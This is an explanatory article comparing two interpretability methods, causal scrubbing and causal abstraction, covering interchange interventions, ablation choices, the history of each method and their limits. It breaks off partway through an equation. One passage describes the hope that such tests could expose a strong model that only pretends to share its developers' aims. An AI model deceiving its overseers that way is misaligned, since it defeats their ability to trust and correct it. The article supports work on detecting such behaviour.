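# Causal scrubbing and causal abstraction: two independently developed tests of explanations of neural networks

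## Testing a claim about how a network computes

Causal scrubbing and causal abstraction are two methods for testing explanations of neural networks. A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps. Training, not a programmer, sets the numbers used in these steps, so nobody knows in advance what the intermediate steps are for. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability propose that a network, or part of it, carries out a computation simple enough for a person to follow, and then look for evidence that it does. Both methods produce such evidence in much the same way. The researcher runs the network on one input, replaces some of its internal values with values from a run on another input, and checks whether the output agrees with the explanation.

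Two groups arrived at this idea separately. Atticus Geiger, Christopher Potts and their collaborators at Stanford University began applying causal abstraction to neural networks in 2020. The underlying theory is older and concerns when a simple causal description correctly summarises a detailed one. Redwood Research, a safety organisation outside the universities, introduced causal scrubbing in 2022. Its eight-author post, *Causal Scrubbing*, appeared on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety. Comparing the two methods shows whether they produce the same result for the same explanation of the same network and, if not, which differences in their design are responsible.

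### The network as a causal model

Most networks compute in layers. A layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it, computes weighted sums of them, applies a simple function to each sum and passes on the results as a new list. The weights are the same for every input, but the numbers passed between layers change. An activation is the value that an internal part of a network takes on a given input. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, use "neuron" for a single entry in a layer's list, so a neuron has one activation on each input and a layer has a list of them.

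A computational graph is a diagram of a computation, in which nodes compute values and edges show which nodes use those values. The same network can be drawn as many different graphs, from one with a node for every neuron to one with a node for every layer. In a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, researchers often give a node to each attention head, a component that carries information from one position in the text to another. Redwood Research permits any redrawing of the graph that leaves the final result unchanged on every input in the dataset.

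A graph of this kind is also a causal model. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) defines a deterministic causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism, which is a function that gives the variable's value from the values of the others. A network fits this definition if each node is treated as a variable and the node's arithmetic as its mechanism. "Deterministic" means that nothing is random, so the input determines every other value. Intervening on the model means replacing the mechanism of one or more variables with a constant and letting the rest of the computation run as before. For example, if two nodes have activations of 3 and 4, a later node that adds them outputs 7. If a researcher sets the first activation to 10, the output becomes 14.

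Geiger and colleagues think claims about a neural network's structure should meet a very high standard of experimental proof, because researchers can measure and set every variable in a network with perfect precision. Few other complex systems allow this. An economist, for example, cannot reset one variable in an economy and run the year again.

Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* describes something of a paradox. All the causal facts about a network are available from the start, and in one sense its behaviour is easy to explain by walking through the arithmetic. But people cannot tell from the arithmetic whether the network treats all groups fairly or is safe to deploy. To judge that, they need a description they can understand and some assurance that it is true of the network.

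### What a hypothesis consists of

Such a description involves two models. The low-level model is the network, written as a computational graph. The high-level model is the simple, human-readable computation that the network supposedly carries out. (Redwood calls them G and I, and Stanford calls them L and H.) An alignment, which Redwood calls a "correspondence", matches parts of the network to nodes of the high-level model. A hypothesis is a high-level model together with its alignment to the network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) calls these two components the "what" and the "where" of an explanation.

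Stanford AI Lab illustrates the idea with a network that adds three numbers and has one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) of three neurons, L1, L2 and L3. In the proposed high-level model, a node S1 adds the first two numbers, a node w stores the third, and a node S2 adds S1 and w. On the input 1, 3, 5, this gives S1 = 4, w = 5 and S2 = 9. The alignment places S1 at neuron L3 and w at neuron L1, and gives L2 no role. The same high-level model with S1 placed at L2 would be a different hypothesis, which could be false even if the original were true.

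In Redwood Research's definition, an alignment of this sort gives only the matching nodes, with no rule for translating a value of one into a value of the other. When S1 is 4, L3's activation need not be 4. It could be −0.7, provided that the rest of the network uses −0.7 as it should use a 4. Under the hypothesis, any node of the network that the alignment leaves out is unimportant for the behaviour in question.

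Hypotheses about trained networks have the same form, with more parts. Redwood's researchers studied, among other networks, a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. They hypothesized that two of its attention heads check whether the string has as many opening as closing parentheses and starts with an opening one, and that another head checks that the nesting depth never falls below zero. A string that passes both checks is balanced, so the high-level model solves the task, but the transformer may solve it differently.

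### Why correct outputs do not settle the matter

An explanation is faithful if it describes how the network actually produces its behaviour, or what Redwood's post calls the "real reasons" behind what a model does. Other writers use the word more loosely, so *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes two senses. Behavioural faithfulness requires only that the explanation and the network produce the same outputs, whereas explanatory faithfulness requires that the steps of the explanation match the network's internal mechanisms. Causal scrubbing and causal abstraction are both attempts to test explanatory faithfulness.

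Running the network and the high-level model on the same inputs and comparing the results can establish only the behavioural kind. For the adding network, consider a rival high-level model that starts by adding the second and third numbers. On the input 1, 3, 5, its intermediate value is 8, where the original model's is 4, but both models output 9. They agree on every possible input because the order of addition does not affect the sum. Input-output data therefore cannot favour one over the other, though they describe different computations and the network might carry out either of them, or neither.

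Any method that relies only on outputs has this weakness. LIME, a popular technique for explaining individual predictions, fits a simple model to a network's behaviour on inputs close to the one of interest. It gives the same explanation for two networks that behave identically but work differently inside. Its proponents present this as an advantage, but Geiger and colleagues object that, without further grounding, such an explanation has no connection to the causal structure between input and output.

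Even if a network's outputs are right, how it computes them matters when the inputs change. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a language model that refuses a user's request. The model may have refused because of an internal concept of toxicity, or because of something that tends to accompany toxicity, such as the mention of a particular demographic group. Both explanations predict nearly the same refusals on data where the two nearly always occur together, but their predictions differ on other data, where a model that relies on the concept of toxicity is much more likely to behave safely.

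Méloux and colleagues studied how many explanations can fit one network, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. In one experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, a function of two bits that is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The network learned to do this perfectly. They searched its sub-networks and found many that compute XOR without error on their own. For a given sub-network, they also found several incompatible accounts of what its neurons compute.

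Interventions did not remove the ambiguity. When the same researchers tested two candidate algorithms by exchanging activations between inputs, both passed with a perfect score, each at more than one place in the network. This limits what Stanford's and Redwood's tests can show. If a hypothesis makes a false prediction about an intervention, something in it is wrong, but even if all its predictions are correct, those of a rival hypothesis may be too.

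Few explanations of real networks are perfectly faithful, so researchers also need to say how faithful an explanation is. Geiger and colleagues treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and let the choice of measure depend on the application. A perfectly faithful explanation may be necessary for safety on some kinds of input, while an approximate one is enough for others.

### Ablation

Researchers intervene on a network to learn more than its outputs can show. A common intervention is ablation, in which the researcher overwrites the activations of some part of the network and measures how the behaviour changes. Performance should suffer if the part is important to the behaviour, and little should change if it has no role. The term recalls lesion studies in neuroscience, where the loss of an ability after damage to a brain region suggests that the region contributed to that ability.

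Ablation methods differ in which value replaces the original activation. A neuron might, for example, have activations of 2, 4 and 9 on the three inputs of a tiny dataset.

- **Zero ablation** sets the activation to 0, whatever the input.
- **Mean ablation** sets it to its average over the dataset, which here is 5.
- **Resampling ablation** sets it to the value it takes on another input, drawn at random from those that the hypothesis treats as equivalent; if the neuron supposedly does not matter, that means any input, and the new value is 2, 4 or 9.

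Causal scrubbing uses resampling, and the Stanford test likewise takes its replacement values from other inputs.

### A network that computes "a OR b"

A very small network is enough to show how the two tests differ. It receives two independent fair bits, *a* and *b*, so the four possible inputs are equally likely, and it outputs *a* OR *b*. Its computational graph has a node A, whose activation equals *a*, a node B, whose activation equals *b*, and an output node that adds the two activations and gives 1 if the total is at least 1 and 0 otherwise.

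The task, however, is to report *a*, so the label (the correct answer for each input) is *a*, and the network should ignore *b*.

| *a* | *b* | Network's output (*a* OR *b*) | Label (*a*) | Is the network right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |

The network is right on three of the four inputs, an accuracy of 75%. It is wrong only when *a* is 0 and *b* is 1.

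Suppose a researcher hypothesizes that the network copies *a* and that *b* does not matter. The high-level model has one intermediate node, which holds *a*, and an output node that repeats it. The alignment matches the intermediate node to A and the output node to the network's output. B has no counterpart because it is unimportant under the hypothesis.

The hypothesis is false, though it is a reasonable one. The network does clearly better than random guessing, which would be right half the time, and it does so because its output depends on *a*. But whenever *a* is 0, the network outputs *b*. It also makes a mistake on a quarter of its inputs, whereas a network that copied *a* would never make a mistake on this task. With four inputs, anyone can see this from the table. A language model has far too many possible inputs to list, so a researcher has to rely on a test's score to tell whether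 a hypothesis about the model is false.

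## Where the two methods came from

Causal abstraction began as a general theory of causal models, which Stanford researchers used to study how language models handle the logic of sentences. Causal scrubbing came out of Redwood Research's attempts to reverse-engineer small transformers and dissatisfaction with how researchers, including Redwood's own, were checking their results. The first Stanford paper appeared in April 2020, and Redwood published its post in December 2022.

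### Stanford: from causal theory to the logic of sentences

Scientists often have two causal descriptions of the same thing, one detailed and one coarse, and the coarse one is not always reliable. Suppose blood contains two kinds of cholesterol, one that raises the risk of heart disease and one that lowers it. The effect of an increase in total cholesterol then depends on which kind increased, so a model with a single variable for the total can't definitely predict it. Temperature is a better summary, because heating a sealed container of gas to a given temperature produces the same pressure whatever the individual molecules are doing.

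Paul Rubenstein and colleagues took up this problem in a 2017 paper on the consistency of causal models at different levels of detail. Roughly, they require that intervening on the detailed model and then summarising the outcome gives the same result as summarising first and then making the corresponding intervention on the coarse model. In 2019 Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern started from this definition and proposed a series of stricter ones. With Frederick Eberhardt, they also dealt with coarse models that are only approximately right. Stanford AI Lab cites these papers, and earlier work by Krzysztof Chalupka and colleagues, as the theory behind its method. Since a neural network is also a causal model, the theory applies to it, with the network as the detailed model and the researcher's explanation as the coarse one.

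The first application was to natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Some of these inferences depend on relations between words. For example, every poodle is a dog, so "she owns a poodle" entails "she owns a dog". Negation reverses the direction, so "she does not own a dog" entails "she does not own a poodle". In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) asked whether neural networks learn how word relations and negation interact. They built a dataset of such sentence pairs, MoNLI, and found that models trained on general-purpose datasets failed systematically on the pairs with negation, but that further training on MoNLI solved the problem.

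That still left open how the improved models got their answers. One algorithm that would work is to find the relation between the two words that differ, then reverse it if the sentences contain a negation. Geiger, Richardson and Potts looked for this algorithm in their best model, a version of BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. They used probes, which are small models trained to read a piece of information from a network's activations. Because a network might not use information that a probe finds, they also used interventions, which can show whether it does. They concluded that BERT had learned the algorithm at least in part.

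Geiger, Hanson Lu, Thomas Icard and Potts moved on to harder sentences in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). They used MQNLI, a dataset that Geiger and others had generated from templates in 2019, in which quantifiers, negation and modifiers interact. In one pair, the first sentence is "every baker happily eats some stale bread", the second is "some angry baker does not eat some bread", and the correct answer is "contradiction". The program that labels the dataset finds the answer by comparing matching phrases, starting with "stale bread" and "bread" and working up a tree of larger phrases to the whole sentences. These steps form a causal model, which the researchers could use as the high-level model to compare with the network.

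BERT did well even on the hardest version of the task, perhaps because its layers had come to contain something like the tree. Interchange interventions only partly supported this explanation. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) reports that a BERT model answered about 90% of the test examples correctly but only partially represented the relations between matching phrases.

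In that paper, Geiger, Icard, Potts and five co-authors proposed to teach BERT the missing structure. They expected a model that fully represented these relations to solve the task perfectly. Their method, interchange intervention training, performs interchange interventions during training and uses the high-level model's output as the correct answer for each one. In the adding network of the previous section, for example, the base input might be 1, 3, 5, while neuron L3 takes its activation from a run on 4, 5, 6. If L3 represents the sum of the first two numbers, it now represents 9. The third number is still 5, so training pushes the network to output 14.

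Training in this way also lets researchers choose beforehand which part of the network corresponds to which node of the high-level model. For a network that already exists, they have to guess this alignment, and Stanford AI Lab describes the number of possible alignments as astronomically large. The group had been using probes and similar tools to pick out promising ones.

By the end of 2022, researchers had applied the method beyond these first problems. Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas used it in 2021 to look for representations of meaning in language models, and the Stanford group applied it to computer vision. Geiger and colleagues submitted their full account of the theory to a journal in January 2023, the month after Redwood's post.

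### Redwood: from ad hoc checks to a general test

In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, a draft from around the beginning of November 2022, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at Redwood complain that mechanistic interpretability research tends to rely on ad hoc checks. One of their examples is a paper by Kevin Meng and colleagues on where GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI, stores facts. Meng's group replaced activations at the location they had identified and observed that the model then behaved as if an altered fact were true. Another example is a paper by Catherine Olsson and colleagues on induction heads, attention heads that help a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Olsson's group offered six lines of evidence that these heads explain how models learn from their context.

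Anyone evaluating such a result has to understand both the explanation and the behaviour in depth, and then rely on their own judgement. Chan and colleagues thought this would not work for larger models, subtler behaviours or bigger teams of researchers. They wanted something like property-based testing in software, where a programmer states a property that the code should have and a tool checks it automatically on many inputs. Ordinary ablation did not meet this need, because it can show that a component matters for a behaviour but is poorly suited to showing what information the component processes.

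The draft says that another Redwood project strongly inspired causal scrubbing. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, the smallest version of GPT-2, completes sentences such as one in which Mary and John go to a store and the text breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification. The researchers attributed most of this behaviour to 26 attention heads, which form a circuit, meaning a part of the network responsible for a behaviour.

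Their results also show that a single check can mislead. They measured how much more strongly the model predicts the right name than the wrong one, and the intact model scored 3.56. When they mean-ablated the attention heads outside the circuit, the score fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the performance. But a simpler circuit came within 0.1 of the intact model, although it left out several heads that the researchers had good reason to include. These included backup heads, which take over when the heads that normally copy the name are missing. Removing the three main copying heads lowered the score by only 5%.

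Wang and colleagues therefore added a harder test, in which they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and compared the two again. The 26-head circuit did well when they chose the heads at random or removed one functional group at a time. But when they searched for the heads whose removal would make the circuit and the model differ most, they found differences of up to 3.09. The circuit was the largest explanation of its kind at the time, but it passed only some of the tests, which the researchers had to devise as they went along.

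The project's most likely contribution to causal scrubbing was path patching, which runs a model on one sentence while replacing a head's output along chosen paths with its output on another sentence. Causal scrubbing also makes its replacements path by path, but Redwood did not specify in its acknowledgement which part of the project inspired the method.

The other acknowledged source was the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies how to make AI systems safe, and in particular Paul Christiano and Mark Xu's work on heuristic arguments. ARC contributed the view that an explanation of a network is less like a mathematical proof than an argument that gives good reasons for its conclusion but may be overturned by later arguments. Chan and colleagues wrote their draft before this work was published, so they must have known of it through direct contact.

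Redwood Research hoped to use the test for more than checking human researchers' work. A computer could search many hypotheses for the one with the best score, or an AI system could learn to propose explanations that score well. Redwood also accepts that large networks may have no explanation that people can understand, and much of its interest was in uses where no person reads the explanation, so the test has to work without human judgement. For example, if developers trust a weak model but not a strong one, an explanation of why the two act alike might reveal, by its structure alone, that the strong model is only pretending to share its developers' aims. The test might also help in training against rare failures, where developers need a mechanical way to judge arguments that a model's internals will lead it to behave badly.

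### The evidence for independence

Stanford's researchers published their method before Redwood made causal scrubbing public, so they could not have taken it from Redwood. This leaves open whether Redwood took anything from Stanford.

Neither the draft nor the published post gives any sign that causal scrubbing drew on causal abstraction. The related-work sections of both cover ablation, Meng and colleagues' causal tracing, and ARC's heuristic explanations, but not causal abstraction. Geiger's name appears nowhere else in the draft, including the appendices and acknowledgements. Redwood Research did not add the Stanford papers when it revised the draft for publication, though it thanks eight people by name for feedback. A reader pointed out the similarity in a comment on the published post.

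The vocabulary differs too. Redwood's terms "correspondence", "resampling ablation" and "scrubbed expectation" do not come from the Stanford papers. There is one small overlap in the draft, where Chan and colleagues write that a hypothesis permits "many other interchanges"; the published version has "replacements" instead. This is very weak evidence of borrowing, because "interchange" is an ordinary word for swapping two things.

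The indirect object identification paper is much stronger evidence that people at Redwood had at least heard of the Stanford work. It came out in November 2022, before the causal scrubbing post, and its introduction cites *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*. Four of the post's eight authors had helped write the paper or commented on it. Buck Shlegeris is one of its five authors, and Wang and colleagues thank Lawrence Chan, Ryan Greenblatt and Nate Thomas for feedback.

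The citation does not show that any of them had studied the Stanford method, because it is one of four supporting a general sentence about the aims of mechanistic interpretability. When Wang and colleagues introduce path patching, they describe it as a generalisation of work by Jesse Vig and colleagues and do not mention Geiger, although interchange interventions, like path patching, replace activations with values from another input. They may have known the Stanford paper only in outline, or one author may have added the reference without the others giving it much thought.

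A missing citation cannot prove that an author has never heard of a work. Authors leave out papers they have forgotten, know only by title or think are about something else, and they also hear about ideas in conversation. Shlegeris, for example, is an author of both a paper that cites Geiger and a post that does not. But the omission is some evidence here, because Redwood's authors explained how causal scrubbing differs from causal tracing, which resembles it less closely than interchange interventions do. If they had recognised the resemblance to Stanford's method, they would probably have explained that difference as well. Deliberate concealment is unlikely, because Redwood had openly cited the Stanford paper only weeks before.

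A 2023 comparison of the two methods describes them as having been developed "mostly independently". The documents from 2022 fit that description, including the qualifier "mostly". They support the view that Redwood arrived at its test without working from Stanford's, but not the stronger claim that nobody at Redwood knew of the Stanford papers.

### Common ancestors

The two methods were developed independently, but they may still share a source in earlier research. The best candidate is causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of one thing's effect on another passes through something in between. Vig and colleagues applied it to language models in 2020, in a study of gender bias. To illustrate the method with the "*a* OR *b*" network from the previous section, suppose both bits are 0, so the output is 0. If a researcher leaves the input as it is but gives node A the activation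 it would have if *a* were 1, the output changes to 1. Changing *a* itself to 1 has the same result, so the whole effect of *a* passes through A.

The influence of Vig and colleagues' causal mediation analysis on Redwood's method is well documented. Path patching generalises their method, and the project that introduced path patching inspired causal scrubbing. Their influence on Stanford's method is less clear. Stanford AI Lab calls causal mediation analysis an early and influential use of interventions, and treats it as a special case of causal abstraction in which the high-level model is a chain of three variables. But the study by Vig and colleagues dates from the same year as the first Stanford paper, and the Stanford group traces its own method to the theory of causal abstraction. Vig's study may have been a parallel development that the group later fitted into its framework.

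The groups had other reading in common by 2022. Both discuss the work of Meng and colleagues, which Stanford AI Lab classes as mediation analysis. Stanford AI Lab also mentions earlier research on circuits in image-recognition networks and suggests that causal abstraction could test that research's claims. Redwood's own work belongs to the same tradition as the circuits research.

Mueller and colleagues later used causal mediation analysis as a framework for interpretability research as a whole. Both methods fit within this framework, which shows that they are logically related but not that their inventors had read the same papers. Still, the example with node A already replaces an activation with one from a different input, as both tests do. Both groups combined this replacement with an explicit high-level model, which lets a researcher predict how each replacement should affect the output.

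## The operation the two methods share

Causal abstraction and causal scrubbing share one operation, the interchange intervention. The researcher runs the network on a base input, replaces an activation with the one from a run on a source input, and reads the resulting output.

### One replacement, step by step

Suppose that in the network that adds three numbers, neuron L3 adds the first two numbers and multiplies the sum by −2, neuron L1 copies the third number, and the output neuron subtracts half of L3's activation from L1's. On the base input (1, 3, 5), L3's activation is −8, L1's is 5, and the output is 5 + 4 = 9. The researcher thinks that L3 represents S1, the sum of the first two numbers, and tests this as follows.

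1. Run the network on the source input 4, 5, 6.
2. Record L3's activation, which is −18.
3. Run the network on the base input 1, 3, 5, as far as the hidden layer.
4. Overwrite L3's activation of −8 with −18, and leave L1 at 5.
5. Let the output neuron compute its result, which is now 5 + 9 = 14.

With S1 set to 9, the high-level model also gives 14. A different network might have L3 add the second and third numbers, again multiplied by −2, while L1 copies the first. It would add correctly on every input, but the replacement would change L3 to −22 and the output to 1 + 11 = 12. A single interchange intervention therefore distinguishes two networks whose ordinary outputs are identical.

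Geiger and colleagues define the operation for any causal model M with input variables, and allow several sources at once. Let s₁, …, sₖ be source inputs, and let X₁, …, Xₖ be sets of variables that do not overlap and include no input variables. Then

IntInv(M, ⟨s₁, …, sₖ⟩, ⟨X₁, …, Xₖ⟩) = ⋃ⱼ Proj[Xⱼ](Solve(M[sⱼ])), for j from 1 to k.

Here M[sⱼ] is the model running on input sⱼ, Solve gives the value of every variable in that run, Proj[Xⱼ] keeps only the values of the variables in Xⱼ, and the union combines the results for all the sources. This produces a list of variables and the values to hold them at. In the example, the list has one entry, L3 = −18. The base input is not in the formula because the researcher uses it only afterwards, running the model on it with those values held fixed.

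Researchers often call this operation "activation patching", but some also use that term for ablation or for arbitrary changes to an activation. Geiger and colleagues propose using "activation patch" for the broad category and "interchange intervention" for this specific operation.

### Resampling ablation is the same replacement

Resampling ablation adds only a rule for choosing the source input. Redwood Research draws it at random from the inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent to the current one. If a part of the network has a counterpart in the high-level model, these are the dataset inputs that give the counterpart the same value as the current input does.

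For the base input 1, 3, 5, S1 is 4, so the source for L3 could be 2, 2, 7 or 4, 0, 1. In the network where L3 adds the first two numbers, its activation is −8 on all three inputs and the output stays at 9. In the other network, the source 2, 2, 7 gives L3 an activation of −18 and the output changes to 1 + 9 = 10, which shows that the hypothesis is false for that network.

Geiger and colleagues describe resampling ablations as interchange interventions in which base and source agree on a high-level variable. Because of this agreement, Redwood's replacements should leave the behaviour unchanged if the hypothesis is true. Stanford's sources can differ from the base in any respect, and the output should then change in the way the hypothesis implies. Redwood also applies its replacements recursively, from the output back to the input.

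### Why nobody has to know the encoding

To set L3 by hand so that it represents 9, a researcher would have to know that the neuron multiplies sums by −2. That is easy to find out for one neuron in a toy network, but an attention head produces a long list of numbers, and nobody knows beforehand how such a list might encode that a string has equally many opening and closing parentheses. With an interchange intervention, the researcher only needs an input that has the property, because running the network on that input produces a valid encoding.

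Geiger and colleagues build this into their definition of an alignment. An activation stands for whatever value the high-level node takes on the input that produced it. For example, −18 stands for 9 because the input 4, 5, 6 produces −18 and has an S1 of 9. An activation that no input produces stands for nothing. If two inputs produce the same activation but give the node different values, the translation fails and the hypothesis is false.

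Because Redwood's alignments do not translate values, its test checks only whether a part of the network and the corresponding high-level node sort the inputs into the same groups. In the "*a* OR *b*" network, "*a*" and "not *a*" sort the inputs into the same two groups, so the test gives the same result whichever one the researcher says node A represents. Redwood thinks this is enough for a meaningful test but accepts that some incorrect hypotheses will pass.

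Replacing an activation without knowing how it encodes the property of interest also carries over everything else the activation encodes. Later Stanford methods reduce this problem by replacing only a learned subspace of the activation.

### Redwood's case against zero and mean ablation

Zero and mean ablation are simpler, since they need no source input. Redwood's objection to them rests on its reading of the claim that a part of a network does not matter. On this reading, the part's activations may need to stay within their usual range and vary in their usual way, but they carry no task-relevant information about the current input. The claim can't mean that nothing uses the activations, because replacing them with enormous numbers would wreck a real network's behaviour. Drawing the activation from a random other input tests exactly what Redwood takes the claim to mean, because it preserves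 the usual distribution of activations and breaks the link to the current input.

Zero and mean ablation do not preserve that distribution. If a neuron's activation is always either −1 or 1, its mean may be 0, a value the rest of the network never received in training. The network's response to such a value is largely accidental.

The accident can also distort the measured performance. Redwood imagines a network that predicts a number and happens to predict higher when an irrelevant module's output is replaced by its mean. On data where the network usually guesses too high, this ablation increases the error, which makes the module look useful. On data where the network usually guesses too low, the same ablation improves the predictions.

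Redwood's remaining argument is that a constant removes variation the network may depend on. In its example, a network is trained with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. The network has three modules and normally uses M1 and M2, but when dropout switches off M2, it uses M3 instead and does almost as well. A researcher who sets M2 to zero also causes the network to use M3, sees little change and concludes that M2 was irrelevant. If the researcher resamples M2 instead, M2 still appears to be on but carries the wrong information, and performance falls sharply. Redwood admits that the example is somewhat unrealistic, though the backup heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small seemed to behave similarly.

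### The reply: resampling inserts false information

The dropout example also supports an objection to resampling. Performance falls because the resampled M2 gives the rest of the network wrong information, though the network could have done almost as well without M2. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) generalizes this objection by separating two effects of replacing an activation. Deletion removes information about the current input. "Spoofing" inserts wrong information, so that the network treats the input as a different one or receives contradictory signals that it never received in training. A measure of a component's importance should capture only deletion, but resampling captures both.

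Their alternative, optimal ablation, replaces the activation with the constant that does the least damage on average. No replacement that ignores the current input can do less. The expected damage from a random replacement is an average of the damage done by many constants, so it cannot be lower than the damage done by the best one. Any extra damage must come from spoofing, since the constant contains no information about the input either.

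Li and Janson measured the difference on Wang and colleagues' task, in which GPT-2 small has to name the indirect object. They assessed damage by comparing the ablated model's predictions with the intact model's. For the median component, the damage from optimal ablation was 11.1% of the damage from zero ablation, 33.0% of that from mean ablation and 17.7% of that from resampling. By this measure, more than four fifths of resampling's typical effect was spoofing, a larger share than for mean ablation.

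The same experiment also gives some support to interchange interventions. In one version, Li and Janson used the same sentence with different names as the source. For the median component, optimal ablation did 88.9% as much damage as this version, so a closely matched source caused little spoofing. The problem comes mostly from drawing the source at random. Matched sentences are easy to write for a task like this one, but Li and Janson doubt that researchers can find them for more general behaviours.

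How much spoofing weakens causal scrubbing depends on the question. Li and Janson ask how well the network could do without a component, while Redwood asks whether the network, as it is, uses the component's information. If it doesn't, putting false information in the component does no harm, so spoofing doesn't count against a true hypothesis. But few hypotheses are entirely true, and spoofing can make a small omission in the others look large. Optimal ablation couldn't fully replace causal scrubbing anyway, because it substitutes a constant. A constant can test whether a component matters, but testing a claim about what the component represents requires replacements that vary with the represented value.

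### What ablations measure

Recent work shows in more detail how much results depend on the choice of replacement. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) credits causal scrubbing with making resampling a common alternative to mean ablation, and notes that researchers often leave such choices implicit. The choice can reverse a comparison of methods. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports that gradient-based techniques for finding important components did well under interchange interventions but much worse under zero ablation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used zero ablation for its main experiments but repeated them with mean ablation, because zero is an arbitrary value for a network.

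*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts the different ablations on one scale. The researchers gave four language models pairs of statements, one true and one false, that were otherwise worded alike, and studied the one or two neurons in each model that contributed most to its verdict. Suppose such a neuron has an activation of 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. For the true statement, a "dose" of +1 leaves the activation at 6, a dose of −1 replaces it with 2, and a dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint, 4, which favours neither verdict. Setting the neuron to zero is a dose of −2, twice that of the swap. Mean ablation is neutral on average if the data contain as many true statements as false ones, but it gave doses as large as 5.1 on individual pairs whose two activations were close together.

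When the data are split evenly between two kinds of statement, about half of the random draws come from the same kind as the original and change almost nothing, while the other half reverse the signal. The average over many draws mixes these two effects, so it doesn't show the size of either. A researcher who chooses the source deliberately knows which kind of replacement was made.

Ahmad and colleagues also offer a different account of backup components. Many later components already worked against the main neurons in the intact models, and this opposition weakened in proportion to the signal. An apparent backup may therefore be a component whose opposition has weakened. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten attention heads they could test fitted this pattern. If the pattern is common, networks like Redwood's dropout example are rarer than they seemed. However, the evidence comes from only one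 true-or-false task and the indirect object task, and Ahmad and colleagues do not rule out real backups elsewhere.

Redwood's broader point holds even without a backup component. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) constructs networks in which replacing the activation of any one of several components reverses the decision, but ablating any one of them by editing the network's weights does not. This can happen in a toy network with two components that each give 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", where the network answers "yes" if their total is above 0.5. When both give 1, setting one to zero leaves a total of 1, and the answer is still "yes". Swapping one to −1 leaves a total of 0, and the answer becomes "no". Each component therefore looks dispensable when ablated and decisive when swapped, even though neither compensates for the loss of the other.

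### Limits set by the data

Both methods take every replacement activation from a real input, so they cannot distinguish two properties that always occur together in those inputs. If the only inputs to the "*a* OR *b*" network were 0, 0 and 1, 1, the false hypothesis that node A holds *b* would make the same predictions as the true one that it holds *a*. Adding the input 1, 0 would reveal the mistake. It has the same *b* as 0, 0, so the false hypothesis predicts that taking A's activation from 0, 0 will leave the output unchanged, but the output changes from 1 to 0. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) compares such cases to two iron filings, only one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. In language data, sentiment and topic may vary together in this way. Redwood acknowledges that even when two properties are only strongly correlated,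 its test gives little indication that a researcher has mistaken a detector of one for a detector of the other.

A test may also lack the inputs it needs. Redwood gives the example of a text with a particular first name at positions 12, 45 and 317 and a particular last name at 13, 46 and 234. A large collection of web text probably contains only one such text. If a hypothesis requires the source to share this property, the only eligible source is the base input, so the replacement changes nothing and the hypothesis passes without being tested. Properties that vary continuously cause a similar problem, because Redwood's rule requires exactly equal values, which two inputs may never have. Stanford's sources need not agree with the base, but they can still supply only values that some available input produces. Writing new inputs helps in both cases, if researchers know how to write them.

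The last limit is that a replacement activation, though the network really produces it, may end up beside activations with which it never occurs. For example, one attention head might carry information from an English sentence while the others process a French one. If a researcher replaces only part of an activation, the resulting activation may itself be one that the network never produces. Suppose the activations of two neurons always lie on a circle of radius 1 that includes (1, 0) and (0, 1). Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is off the circle. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves that, for most shapes that natural activations could form, enough swaps of this kind must produce activations that no real input produces.

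Unnatural combinations can make a true hypothesis fail or a false one pass. In Redwood's example of a false one passing, two components each add an error of 1 or −1 to the output, always with the same sign, so the total error is 2 or −2. If the sources for the two are independent, the errors cancel half the time, and a hypothesis that overlooks their connection appears more accurate than it is. A replacement can also produce the right output through a pathway that is inactive on ordinary inputs. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) deliberately adds such pathways to real models, so that the misleading interventions are known, and then measures how well various detectors find them.

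A reader of Redwood's post suggested also making replacements that should change the behaviour, and checking that it does change. Redwood replied that this might be a good idea, but could push the network so far from its normal operation that even a correct hypothesis would fail. Stanford's test relies on replacements of this kind.

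## Stanford's test

In Stanford's test, the researcher uses the high-level model to predict the effect of each replacement, then checks whether the network's output matches. The theory of causal abstraction gives the exact condition this check is based on.

### Two routes to one result

Rubenstein and colleagues' consistency requirement, applied to a network, compares two routes to a high-level result. A researcher can intervene on the network and then translate the outcome, or translate the intervention first and then run the high-level model with it. If the high-level model describes the network correctly, both routes end in the same place. Geiger and colleagues write this condition as an equation:

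τ(Solve(L[i])) = Solve(H[ω(i)])

- L is the network and H is the high-level model.
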